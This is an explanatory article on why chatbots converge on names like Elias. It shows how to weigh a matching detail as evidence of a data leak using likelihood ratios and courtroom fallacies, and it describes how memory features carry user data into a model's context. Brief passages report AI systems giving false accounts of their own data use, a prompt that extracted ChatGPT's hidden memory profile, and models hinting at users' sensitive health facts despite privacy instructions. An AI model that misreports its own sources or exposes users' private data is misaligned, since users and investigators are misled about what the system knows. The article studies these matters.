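The lighthouse keeper Elias is the best-documented case of convergent generation in stories. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno gave four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each per model, which produced 20,000 stories. Of these, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara; the place "lighthouse"; and the occupations keeper, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian and conductor. "Lighthouse" alone was in 51.2% of the stories, and Elias was in 26.5%. The most common name outside the eleven words was Marcus, in about 9%.

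In a sample of 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021, the name "Elias" appears 2.7 times per million words. In the generated stories, it appears 2,428 times per million words, about 900 times as often.

The paper found some combination of "lighthouse", "Elias" and "keeper" in 66.6% of the stories, but only 26.5% have an Elias. Gizmodo incorrectly reported in *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named ‘Elias Thorne’?* that Elias the lighthouse keeper appeared in two-thirds of them.

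The paper's summary reports little difference between the models. That is fair for the lighthouse but not for the names, as the rates per million words show:

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

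Gemini used "Elias" more than a thousand times as often as Claude did, so if another company's model doesn't produce a suspicious name, that doesn't prove the name leaked. The first model may just produce that name unusually often. If the other model does produce it too, no leak is needed to explain the name.

Hamilton and Mimno then searched OLMo 3's training data for the source. The eleven words were rare in the roughly 3.9 billion pre-training documents, even in those that a classifier marked as fiction. Only 3.8% of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data had any of the eleven words. (The text gives the number of these stories as 3,053, but the counts by stage add up to 3,010.) The share was 3.0% in the fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the preference data (counting only the answers marked as better) and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

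The words therefore became more concentrated in the later stages but were still a small minority. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a small amount of data can have a disproportionate effect when the training method is powerful. The trace shows where the words occur, but showing that these stories caused the habit would require removing them and retraining the model.

OLMo's three names fit the idea that training exaggerates existing differences. In the stories in its post-training data, Elara occurs 108 times per million words, Elias 53 times and Mara 22 times. The stories OLMo writes keep that order but widen the gaps. Elara is more than seven times as common as Elias, up from about twice, and Elias is more than ten times as common as Mara, up from 2.4 times. Raising the ratios in the training data to a power of about 2.7 roughly reproduces both of OLMo's ratios. However, three names are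 too few to establish a rule, and the formula above starts from a model's probabilities, not from word counts in its data.

### Why models from different companies agree

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the most cited study of agreement between companies' models. The researchers tested more than 70 models and focused on 25, collecting 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 71% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, reached 81% and shared whole phrases in a description of iPhone cases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

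These percentages are hard to interpret without a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, close to the bottom of the range for models from different companies. Much of the measured agreement may therefore come from answering the same request in a similar style.

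Some of the convergence remains, since the original study's pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers included a river. But people have long compared time to a river, and neither study measured how often they would choose that metaphor.

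Two other studies did compare models with people. Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that stories by ten models were more alike than human stories from a Reddit writing forum. Parikh counted exact one-word answers instead of measuring similarity. When asked for a tree, models from more than twenty developers answered "oak" 95% of the time, while 31% of people in an older survey gave it as their first answer. The models' answers were more concentrated than the people's in 18 of 20 categories. The comparison is imperfect because the survey participants were American undergraduates around 2004 who were asked to list as many examples as they could.

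Different models often have the same second most common answer as well. When the condiment in a model's answer was not ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time. Two companies' chatbots can therefore share a detail that neither gives very often.

One source of this agreement is similar pre-training. Base models from different developers are trained on heavily overlapping text, and Parikh's test showed that they already favour many of the same answers. Later training can still change how closely a model's answers match those of other models. DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, yet V3.2's answers were much less common. The gap narrowed at a temperature of zero, which suggests that the later training mostly widened the range of answers. It also changed many of the models' most common answers, which differed between the two in 40 of the 96 categories.

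### Shared data, source texts and avoidance

Favourite details can pass directly from one company's models to another's through synthetic data, meaning training text written by other models. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the fine-tuning examples for OLMo 3, which comes from a non-profit institute in the United States, include text by two Chinese companies' models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and by several of OpenAI's GPT models. Whether any particular name spread this way is still conjecture. Fortier and colleagues' sandwich experiment suggests that a few borrowed examples would strengthen a name the model already favours more easily than they would introduce a new one.

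"Serendipity" shows how hard such a trace can be. The models in Parikh's census gave this word 46% of the time when asked to pick any word. OLMo's largest base model never gave it in 199 valid answers, but after fine-tuning the model gave it 14% of the time, more than any other word. The word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of these, an imitation of a random-word tool returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. The timing points to fine-tuning as the source, but Parikh did not test this by removing those examples and retraining the model. The word's share then fell to 7% after preference training and 2% after reinforcement learning, so later stages don't always strengthen a favourite.

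Shared preference data could also spread a style. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that Llama, Qwen and Gemma models supply many of the answers in widely used preference collections. It suggests that reward models trained on these collections may score familiar styles highly, whatever their quality. The evidence is a correlation between rewards and the probability that particular models assign to the text. It concerns style in general, not names.

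The evidence suggests that models do not converge only because they repeat whatever is most common in their source texts. The eleven story words are rare in novels and on the web, and the winning answer in Parikh's census was the most common word among the candidates in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but models asked for a vegetable gave "carrot" 92% of the time and "potato" in 4 of 828 answers. However, overall frequency is a crude measure. A name could be rare in general but common in the opening lines of the kind of story that a short request calls for, and these studies did not measure that.

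Hamilton and Mimno also suggest that models favour Elias because training steers them away from copyrighted characters and adult material. Many of the post-training stories for OLMo 3 are fan fiction about cartoons and video games, and some contain sexual content or crude humour that OLMo rarely writes. Hamilton and Mimno call this explanation speculation and leave it to future work. Avoidance could explain why the cartoon characters disappear, but it only weakly explains why models favour Elias. In the reward formula, lowering the reward for one group of answers raises the probability of all the others by the same factor, so every other inoffensive name would gain in the same proportion as Elias.

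## How improbable is a match, and where does intuition go wrong?

When a chatbot names a user's colleague, the user usually asks how likely that was to happen by chance. The user also needs to ask how likely it would have been if a leak had occurred, because the strength of the evidence depends on how the two probabilities compare.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule combines this comparison with what the investigator believed beforehand. Let L mean that stored data containing the detail reached the context when the reader did not expect it, N that this did not happen, and E that the detail appeared in the output. Then

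P(L | E) / P(N | E) = [P(L) / P(N)] × [P(E | L) / P(E | N)]

The bar means "given". The left side is the posterior odds, the odds of a leak once the match is known. P(L)/P(N) is the prior odds, and the last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 50, the posterior odds are 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%.

P(E | N) is the base rate, b, as long as the control runs reproduce the original request. Those runs use the same weights and the same prompt, so b already includes the chance that the model memorized the detail or inferred it from clues. P(E | L) can't be more than 1, so the likelihood ratio can't be more than 1/b. A common detail is therefore never strong evidence of a leak, however private it feels. The counts from Voss and Irregular give these upper limits:

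| Detail | Matches | Highest possible ratio | Range, from the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Chen, as a software developer | 100 of 100 | 1 | 1.0–1.04 |
| Claude's favourite password | 18 of 50 | 2.8 | 2.0–4.1 |
| Kira Voss, as a spaceship pilot | 31 of 100 | 3.2 | 2.5–4.4 |
| Marcus Chen, as "the protagonist" | 1 of 100 | 100 | 18–570 |

The name Marcus Chen is no evidence of a leak if the request was for a software developer's name, but it could be fairly good evidence if the request was for a protagonist's name.

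The actual ratio is usually below the limit, because a model with the colleague's emails in its context might still call the hero David. If the model would use the colleague's name 40% of the time, the ratio for the protagonist is 0.4/0.01, or 40. For the software developer, the ratio would be 0.4, so the match would count slightly against a leak.

People may already reason a little like this. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001), in *Randomness and Coincidences*, argue that judgments about coincidence make more sense as inferences about what process produced an event than as estimates of the event's probability. Ten heads in a row is as improbable as any other specific sequence of ten fair coin flips, 1 in 1,024, but it seems suspicious because a two-headed coin would produce it every time. If this account is right, people go wrong more by misjudging the probabilities they compare than by comparing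 the wrong things.

### Rare among people, common among outputs

A name that is rare among people can be common in a chatbot's output, so a user who knows only one Marcus Chen may wrongly infer that the chatbot was unlikely to pick that name. An investigator who took the base rate of Leo from French births (0.7%) instead of from Mozo Quesada and colleagues' French stories (16.6%) would calculate a maximum likelihood ratio of 143 instead of about 6.

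The error is far larger for passwords. The 100-bit rating of the password Claude generates most often would imply a likelihood ratio of up to about 10³⁰ for a match, but the control runs support a ratio of only 2 to 4.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Suppose a name appears in 1% of outputs when there is no leak, and the prior probability of a leak is 1 in 1,000. A match then raises the probability of a leak to at most about 9%, because a leak can make the name at most 100 times more likely to appear. The intuitive answer of 99% comes from confusing the probability of a match given no leak with the probability of no leak given a match.

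Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, named this the prosecutor's fallacy after an experienced prosecutor used it in conversation with one of them. The prosecutor argued that if a suspect shares the culprit's blood type, and 10% of people have that type, the suspect is 90% likely to be guilty. Thompson and Schumann point out that, by the same logic, if every lawyer and a tenth of the population owned a briefcase, any briefcase owner would be 90% likely to be a lawyer. Most briefcase owners are not lawyers, because non-lawyers far outnumber lawyers. If a suspect's prior probability of guilt is 20%, the blood match raises it to 71%.

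### Multiplying details that go together

A match on several details looks much less likely than a match on one, and investigators sometimes multiply the separate probabilities to show how unlikely it is. Multiplying them is valid only if the details are independent, meaning that the presence of one does not change the probability of another.

The standard warning about multiplying probabilities comes from a 1964 purse-snatching in Los Angeles. Witnesses described a white woman with a blond ponytail who left in a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Malcolm and Janet Collins fitted the description. At their trial the prosecutor assigned a probability to each of six characteristics, including 1/10 for a partly yellow car and 1/4 for a man with a moustache, and multiplied them to get 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted both. In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme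 Court of California reversed Malcolm's conviction. The prosecutor had no evidence for any of the six figures and had not shown that the characteristics were independent. The court noted that most men with beards arguably have moustaches too. If all of them did, the factor of 1/4 would be redundant and the result would be 1 in 3 million.

The court also showed that the figure would not have proved guilt even if it had been correct. Among 12 million couples, we would expect one to fit the description. The chance that none fits is about 37%, that exactly one fits about 37%, and that two or more fit about 26%. Since the witnesses had seen one such couple, we can rule out the first case, and the chance that at least one more existed is 26/63, or just over 40%.

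The first names and surnames that a model invents also depend on each other. When Voss asked for the name of a protagonist's husband, Michael came up 26 times in 100 and Chen 20 times. If the two were independent, we would expect about 5 Michael Chens, but there were 14. The likelihood ratio for a match on the full name is therefore at most about 7, rather than the 19 or so we would get by assuming independence.

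The simplest way to handle dependent details is to count how often the whole combination appears in the control runs. Another is to multiply the probabilities of the details, each conditional on the ones before it, since P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) even when A and B are dependent. In one password that Irregular examined, GPT-5.2 assigned the fifteenth character a probability of 99.7% given the preceding ones. That character adds almost no evidence, but treating it as a random choice among 70 characters would inflate the apparent ratio by a factor of 70.

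Courts sometimes accept multiplied probabilities. By the time of *People v. Soto* (1999), the same Californian court had accepted a modified product rule for DNA matches, based on the figures most favourable to the accused within scientifically based ranges of probabilities.

### Matches that people choose afterwards

The user with the colleague called Marcus Chen had not said before reading the story which name would be suspicious, and a sister's name, an old address or a childhood dog's name might have been just as startling. If there are 50 such details, each with an independent 1% chance of appearing, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. A match on one detail named in advance could have a likelihood ratio of up to 100, but "something in the story matched my life" has a ratio of at most about 2.5.

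*Explaining coincidence* (2012), from the statistical software company SAS, considers newspapers and a daily three-digit lottery. Any one printed number has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the winning number. Across many newspapers and a full year, however, the chance that none prints a same-day match is only 16%.

People also forget the misses. A blog by the textbook publisher Macmillan Learning points out that people notice remarkable coincidences in hindsight, without having predicted them, and overlook the occasions when none occurs. Suppose a chatbot makes ten specific statements about a user, who posts the two correct ones and leaves out the eight wrong ones. Suppose each statement would be right 90% of the time if the model had the user's file and 10% of the time if it were guessing. Each hit then multiplies the odds of a leak by 9, so the two posted hits seem to multiply them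 by 81. But each miss divides the odds by 9, so all ten statements together multiply them by 9² / 9⁸, or about 1/531,000, which is strong evidence that the model did not have the file.

The number of users creates a similar problem on a larger scale. If each user has a one-in-a-million chance per day of seeing a startling match, a service with a billion users will produce about 1,000 such matches a day without any leak. Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller made this argument about coincidences in 1989. MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers* quotes their principle: "With a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen." They estimated that one-in-a-million events should happen close to 100,000 times a year in the United States, which fits a population of about 250 million with one opportunity per person per day.

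If someone names a detail in advance and then sees it in an output, the number of other users does not change the likelihood ratio. It does matter to a journalist or auditor who hears only from people with a match, because some reports will arrive whether or not there is a leak. The auditor can do better by comparing the number of matches expected from leaks with the number expected from chance. If leaks cause 10 startling matches a day and chance causes 1,000, about 1% of the matches come from leaks.

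### Why vague statements feel personal

Some supposed leaks involve no name or number. The chatbot describes the user's character or worries, and the user feels it must have read something private. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, tested this feeling on 39 psychology students. A week after they took a personality test, each received a sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book. On average, the students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements and rated how well the sketch revealed their character at 4.26 out of 5.

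Such statements have very high base rates. Of the 39 students, 38 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves. If a chatbot makes that statement and the user finds it true, the likelihood ratio is at most 39/38, or about 1.03.

People respond to supposed AI predictions in much the same way. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, gave 238 people made-up predictions about their investing behaviour and attributed them to AI, astrology or personality psychology. In the reference group (women with a bachelor's degree who received positive predictions), the AI prediction's estimated validity rating was 5.1 out of 7, and its personalization rating was slightly higher. Negative predictions scored about 1.2 points lower for validity, so an unflattering description is less likely to produce this effect.

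A user's feeling that a chatbot knows them is weak evidence that it has their personal data. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. For some participants the chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, for others it had their answers to a long survey, and for the rest it had neither. Participants rated the version with summaries 0.67 standard deviations more personalized than the version with neither, and the version with survey answers 0.79 standard deviations more.

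These differences can be turned into approximate likelihood ratios. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width whose averages are d standard deviations apart, a rating x standard deviations above the control average has the ratio

exp(dx − d²/2)

With d = 0.67, the likelihood ratio is about 1.6 for a user who feels one standard deviation more known than the average control participant, and about 3 at two standard deviations. Discomfort seems even less informative, since neither personalized version differed significantly from the control in how creepy people found it.

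### Dismissing a real leak

The points so far can make an investigator too sceptical of a match. Thompson and Schumann describe this opposite mistake, which they call the defense attorney's fallacy. Suppose the suspect and the culprit share a blood type found in 1% of people. The defence argues that the match is irrelevant because 10,000 people in a city of a million have that blood type. But almost none of those people are suspects. If the other evidence gives a 20% probability of guilt, the match raises it to 96%.

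A matching name can be evidence of a leak even if thousands of users get the same name by chance. If a service writes a million stories a day and a name appears in 1% of them by chance, 10,000 users will see it daily without a leak. But if a user's other evidence puts the probability of a leak at 20%, the match could still raise it to as much as 96%.

In their first experiment, Thompson and Schumann asked 144 students to judge a robbery suspect whose hair matched one from the robber's mask, when 2% of people would match. Nineteen students committed the prosecutor's fallacy by putting the probability of guilt at exactly 98%, and 18 committed the defence attorney's fallacy by not changing their estimate at all. The wording affected which mistake they made. When the expert gave a 2% chance that an innocent person would match, 16 of 72 students committed the prosecutor's fallacy and 6 the defence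 attorney's. When the expert instead said that 2% of people, or 20,000 in a city of a million, would match, the numbers were 3 and 12. An auditor who reports a base rate in only one of these forms may push readers towards the corresponding mistake.

In this experiment and a second one, the students generally gave the statistics less weight than Bayes' rule requires. *Probabilistic Scientific Evidence* reports two studies in which mock jurors also underused the statistics. Neither study found evidence of the prosecutor's fallacy. The usual warning that people give numbers too much weight is therefore only partly right.

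Some details really are close to decisive. Suppose a company's software assigns each customer a random identifier of 128 bits, or 32 hexadecimal digits. Let q(s) be the probability that a model without access to the customer's data writes the string s. The identifier is equally likely to be any of the 2¹²⁸ strings, so the probability of a match is

Σₛ q(s) × 2⁻¹²⁸ ≤ 2⁻¹²⁸

because the q(s) add up to at most one. The model's favourite strings don't matter here, since the software drew the identifier independently of them. Nor does a large number of users explain such a match. If a billion users each received 100 answers a day, and each answer contained one string, the expected number of users who saw their own identifier by chance would be about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ a day.

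This argument works only for an identifier generated by a proper random process. Irregular found that coding agents made up database passwords and access keys and wrote them into configuration files, including a long key in which digits and letters mostly alternate. Such a key looks random to a person but may have a high base rate, so the investigator needs to know how the company generated the identifier.

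A truly random identifier can also appear in an answer without a leak. The user may have pasted it into the conversation and forgotten, or the model may have memorized it from a public web page or retrieved it through a search. These possibilities are far more likely than a 1 in 2¹²⁸ coincidence, so in practice they limit the likelihood ratio, just as laboratory error limits the value of a DNA match.

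Control runs alone can't establish a very large ratio, because even 1,000 runs without a match support a ratio of at most about 260. A ratio in the millions requires other knowledge, such as how the software creates its identifiers.

The claim that the model only hallucinated a detail, meaning that it made the detail up, also needs evidence. It implies that the model would sometimes produce the detail with no relevant data available, which control runs can test. If the detail appears in none of 200 such runs, its base rate is probably below 2%, and invention becomes a less plausible explanation.

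To attribute a match to invention, an investigator also has to account for every detail that matched. Suppose an answer gives a colleague's name, employer and four-digit phone extension, and nothing in the prompt hints at any of them. If the name has a base rate of 1%, the correct employer follows that name 2% of the time, and the correct extension follows both 1 time in 1,000, the combination has a probability of 1 in 5 million. This calculation uses the probability of each detail given the earlier ones, unlike the prosecutor's calculation in the Collins case. The figures here are hypothetical, and a real investigation would need to measure or defend its own.

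Sceptics can commit the prosecutor's fallacy too. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) notes that defence lawyers have used it to argue for innocence. A provider with a billion customers might object that a random fault had only a one-in-a-billion chance of exposing this particular customer's record. That is true, but it leaves out the chance that the model would write the same record without a fault. If that chance is one in 10¹⁵, the likelihood ratio is a million to one in favour of the fault.

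It can be hard to show that a match was chance. In the weeks before the Allied landings in Normandy in June 1944, the *Daily Telegraph* crossword included the secret code words Utah, Omaha, Mulberry, Neptune and Overlord. According to *Unlikely Events and Coincidence*, an intensive investigation by British intelligence found that the compiler knew nothing of the invasion and had in effect chosen the words at random. Others have since disputed that explanation. Even if the compiler was not a spy, he could have picked up the words from someone else without knowing what they meant. The base rate of each word in crosswords would also have helped, since Utah and Neptune are ordinary answers and Overlord is less so.

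MathWorld's *Coincidence* gives Diaconis and Mosteller's definition of a coincidence as a surprising concurrence of events that seem meaningfully related but have no apparent causal connection. A leak that nobody has traced yet also fits this definition, because its causal connection is not apparent. *Coincidence Judgment in Causal Reasoning* treats the feeling of coincidence as a sign that an unknown cause may be at work. A chatbot user who has that feeling therefore has a good reason to run some controls, even if most checks find nothing.

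### A worked example

Suppose the hero of the user's story had been called Tobias Lindqvist, after another colleague in the same emails. The user reruns the request 200 times with the emails removed from the model's context, and the name appears twice, a base rate of 1%. Suppose also that the model would use the name in 40% of stories if it had the emails in context. The likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.01 = 40.

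The result now depends on how likely a leak was before the story appeared. These priors are made up:

- If the chatbot's memory feature is on and has stored the emails, the chance that they reached this conversation might be 1 in 10. The prior odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying by 40 gives 40 to 9, or 82%.
- If the user had turned memory off, a fault might still load the emails 1 time in 10,000. The posterior odds are 40 to 9,999, or 0.4%.
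- If only another customer's files contain the name, the chance that a fault delivered them to this user might be 1 in a million. The posterior probability is then about 0.004%.

The same story with the same control runs can therefore leave a leak either probable or extremely unlikely. The table also includes a case where the name Marcus Chen appears every time, with or without the emails, and a case with a random identifier. For the identifier, the chance of a match is again 40% after a leak. Without a leak it is 1 in 100,000, mainly because the user might have pasted the identifier in and forgotten. If a search of the conversation and the web finds no such source, the chance of a match without a leak falls to 1 in 100 million.

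| Prior probability of a leak | Marcus Chen (ratio 1) | Tobias Lindqvist (ratio 40) | Identifier before the search (ratio 40,000) | Identifier after the search (ratio 40 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 82% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 80% | 99.98% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0.004% | 4% | 98% |

The 82% is imprecise because the base rate comes from only 2 matches in 200 runs. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.3% to 3.6%, which puts the posterior between about 55% and 94%. The posterior also depends on the 40%, which is an assumption. If the model would use a name from the emails in only 5% of stories, the ratio falls to 5 and the posterior to 36%.

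However often the model would use leaked data, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/b, where b is the base rate. A match can therefore make a leak more likely than not only if the prior odds are greater than b. For Claude's favourite password, with a base rate of 36%, the prior probability of a leak would have to be above 26%. For the cross-user leak, with a prior of 1 in a million, the base rate would have to be below about 1 in a million. Showing that with control runs alone would take nearly four million runs without a match, so a matching name by itself will almost never establish such a leak.

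## How does user data reach a model's context?

In the Tobias Lindqvist example, the probability of a leak depended heavily on how easily the emails could have reached the conversation. Software outside the model assembles the context before each answer and can, by design or because of a fault, add stored text the user did not expect.

### What the services store and look up

The simplest store is a list of saved memories, short notes such as "works with Marcus Chen" that the service keeps apart from the chats and can add to a later conversation. ChatGPT saves some notes at the user's request and others unprompted, and Claude now does much the same. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves notes by topic during a chat, so a fact from one conversation is available in the next. The notes cover "the people and places in your work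 and life", which would include a colleague's name. They leave out health, religion and similar subjects unless the user opts in, and they never include government ID numbers. If Claude produced a user's passport number, a saved note would be an unlikely source, though the number could have come from an old chat that Claude had searched.

Some services also write summaries. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a newer version of the feature that continually updates a broad summary of relevant context instead of keeping a list of separate notes. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes "personalised insights" that Gemini draws from past chats. When the software adds a summary to a new chat along with the hidden instructions, facts in the summary can affect responses to unrelated requests.

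When the model calls a tool to search past chats, the software finds matching passages and adds them to the context. Claude offers this on paid plans and shows each search in the chat. When Willison asked an earlier version of Claude to list its tools, he found one for searching old conversations and another for fetching recent ones.

A model can also get a colleague's name from connected mail and files, even if the user has never typed it into a chatbot. ChatGPT can draw on Gmail and on files the user has stored with it. Gemini can connect to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, and the user's search and YouTube histories, and Google says it uses them for insights about the user's relationships and the "people in your world". Much of the text in an inbox was written by other people, and the user may never have read it, so they may not recognize a detail from their own data.

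Products can also share user data. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that chats share one memory with Cowork, a product for delegating longer tasks. A name that comes up while Cowork prepares a budget can therefore appear in a later chat. Claude can also import memories from other companies' chatbots, so a fact that a user told only ChatGPT could appear in a Claude chat without any malfunction.

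A correct city is weak evidence of a leak, because location often comes from the internet connection. Gemini always collects the user's general area, by default from their IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) or from the home or work address in their Google account. Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?* says Claude may use the IP address to find the user's city or region for features such as web search. ChatGPT may also use the name on the user's account, even if the user has never mentioned it in a chat.

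Memory can also shape what a model searches for on the web. For example, ChatGPT may add a user's city or diet to a search for restaurants. The answer then contains only public information, but the user's private details affect which information appears.

### What users can see, switch off and delete

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can read | A summary that may omit details, and saved memories | All saved notes, by topic | A summary |
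| Signs that an answer used stored data | A list of sources, possibly incomplete | Visible searches and links to old chats | An attempt to mention connected sources |
| What the user can turn off | Memory as a whole, and in some versions past chats separately | Memory (pause or reset) and chat search | Memory and each connected app |
| After the user deletes a chat | Separate saved memories remain | Notes from the chat remain | Gemini stops using the chat to personalize answers |
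| Time to delete data | Up to 30 days | Same retention rules as for chats | About two months |
| How long copies of temporary chats last | Up to 30 days | At least 30 days on business plans | 72 hours |

Deletion has exceptions. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* exempts chats that the company has already separated from the user's account or must keep for security or legal reasons. Google's two-month deletion period often includes a recovery period of up to a month, and copies can also remain in encrypted backups. If a human reviewer has read a Gemini chat, Google keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes the original.

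Someone investigating an output needs to know when the service stops using a user's data. Deleting an email from Gmail may not affect Gemini until days later. Google also warns that Gmail and past chats can each supply the information without the other, so a user has to disconnect Gmail and delete any chats that mention the email's contents. A name that reappears in an output the day after a user deletes the email may therefore still come from that email.

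Claude and ChatGPT also differ in what happens when a user turns memory off. Conversations held while Claude's memory is paused are never added to it. If a user turns ChatGPT's memory back on, it may form new memories from any chats still in the history. Even with memory off, ChatGPT still makes limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

A temporary chat in ChatGPT can start with or without existing memories, and the user must choose before it begins. If the name Marcus Chen appears in a temporary chat that uses memories, it may still have come from them.

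The list of sources under a ChatGPT answer is the most convenient way to check whether user data reached the context by an intended route. If the list links to the email about Marcus Chen, the email was probably in the context. OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor that shaped the answer, so the email may have been in the context even without a link. The list doesn't appear when a user shares the conversation through a link, so the user should save the original page for any colleague who needs to examine the sources.

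### The Half Moon Bay sign

Willison (2025), in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, gives an example of retrieval that worked as designed but still surprised him. He gave ChatGPT a photo of a dog and asked it to dress the dog in a pelican costume. The new picture had a large background sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the California town where he is based, which he had not mentioned in his request.

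ChatGPT's explanation was that the sign suited the photo's setting and that Willison had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. Such an explanation is weak evidence, as Bard's false claim about Gmail showed. Willison found better evidence with a prompt that made ChatGPT print the profile it receives at the start of each new chat. The profile placed him in Half Moon Bay and dated his mentions of it from June to October 2024. The printout is also generated text, but it included his account name, which a model without access to his account would probably not have guessed.

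Willison first assumed that ChatGPT was searching his old chats, but Johann Rehberger's investigation suggested that the software was inserting a summary into every new conversation. That would explain how a town could get into a request about a dog, since nothing in the request had to match the old chats. Willison also had to restart an experiment testing whether a model could work out where a photo was taken, because he realized that the summary had already given it his neighbourhood.

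This was memory leakage, though only of Willison's own data. He did not measure how often ChatGPT would add this sign for a stranger. ChatGPT might associate pelicans with a few seaside towns, so the base rate is probably low but above zero.

In 2025 he found that archiving a chat was one way to keep it out of the profile. OpenAI now instructs users who want to delete a memory to also remove the information from archived chats, so archiving no longer reliably keeps a chat out of later answers.

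### Notes that users never dictated

A memory can contain something the user never said, so a user who searches their chats for the source of a detail may find nothing. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had saved about real users. Eighty regular users, mostly from Europe and the United States, obtained their ChatGPT histories under EU data protection law and donated them. Sixty-five of the histories contained memory updates. The 2,050 updates came from 1,058 conversations with 22,971 user messages, or about one update for every eleven messages.

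Only 84 updates, or 4%, followed a message with an explicit request such as "remember" or "save". The researchers classed the other 96% as initiated by ChatGPT. They identified requests by searching for set words, so they would have missed requests worded differently. But even if there were several times as many requests, most updates would still be unrequested.

To see how well the notes matched the conversations, the researchers had GPT-4o compare each one with the user's full history:

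| Relation to what the user wrote | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Stated directly, paraphrased or summarized | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Not supported | 4% |

One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana. GPT-4o rated this memory as weakly supported, since a person can ask on someone else's behalf. It rated some other memories too low because their facts came from uploaded files it did not have. On average, 84% of the words in a memory also appear in the user's history. The paper's summary reports this as 84% of memories being directly grounded in what users wrote, but a memory can share most of its words with the history and still say something new.

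By GPT-4o's count, 28% of the memories contained personal data as EU law defines it, most often names, and 7% contained especially sensitive data, usually about health. About half of the memories recorded something psychological, such as a wish or a fear. The counts of personal data are rough, since GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' only 73% of the time on average. The study covers only notes that ChatGPT saved with its memory tool, so the broader summaries may contain more or fewer inferences.

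An inferred memory is recorded in the memory settings, not in the chats. Users who check only their old messages might conclude that a correct detail came from another person's data, or that the model invented a wrong detail when it actually copied an incorrect memory.

Stored facts can also affect an answer without appearing in it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave five recent models the memories of fictional users and asked them to handle routine messages, such as a hotel booking. Some memories pointed to a sensitive fact, such as diabetes, that the task did not require. A second model then read only the incoming message and the reply, and had three guesses at the sensitive fact. The researchers also measured how often it guessed correctly when the memories held no such fact, and subtracted that base rate.

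When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol never named the condition, but for 25% of the tasks, after this correction, at least one of five replies let the second model guess it. The rate was about 16% for both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. One typical clue was a request for a fridge for medical supplies. Some clues were almost explicit, such as a mention of carrying insulin, which did not count as naming diabetes because "insulin" was not on the researchers' list. Still, an investigator who searches answers only for the exact text of a memory will miss many cases in which the memory had an effect.

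### When one user's data reaches another

A cross-user leak requires a fault, and what the wrong person sees depends on where the fault occurs. If the service sends a correctly generated answer to the wrong browser, the person using that browser receives a complete reply to a stranger's question. If the software adds a stranger's text while assembling the context, the user gets an answer to their own question with the stranger's details in it. The story about Marcus Chen answered the user's own request, so a misrouted reply can't explain it. A misrouted reply should also leave a mismatch in the service's logs between the account that asked the question and the one that received the answer.

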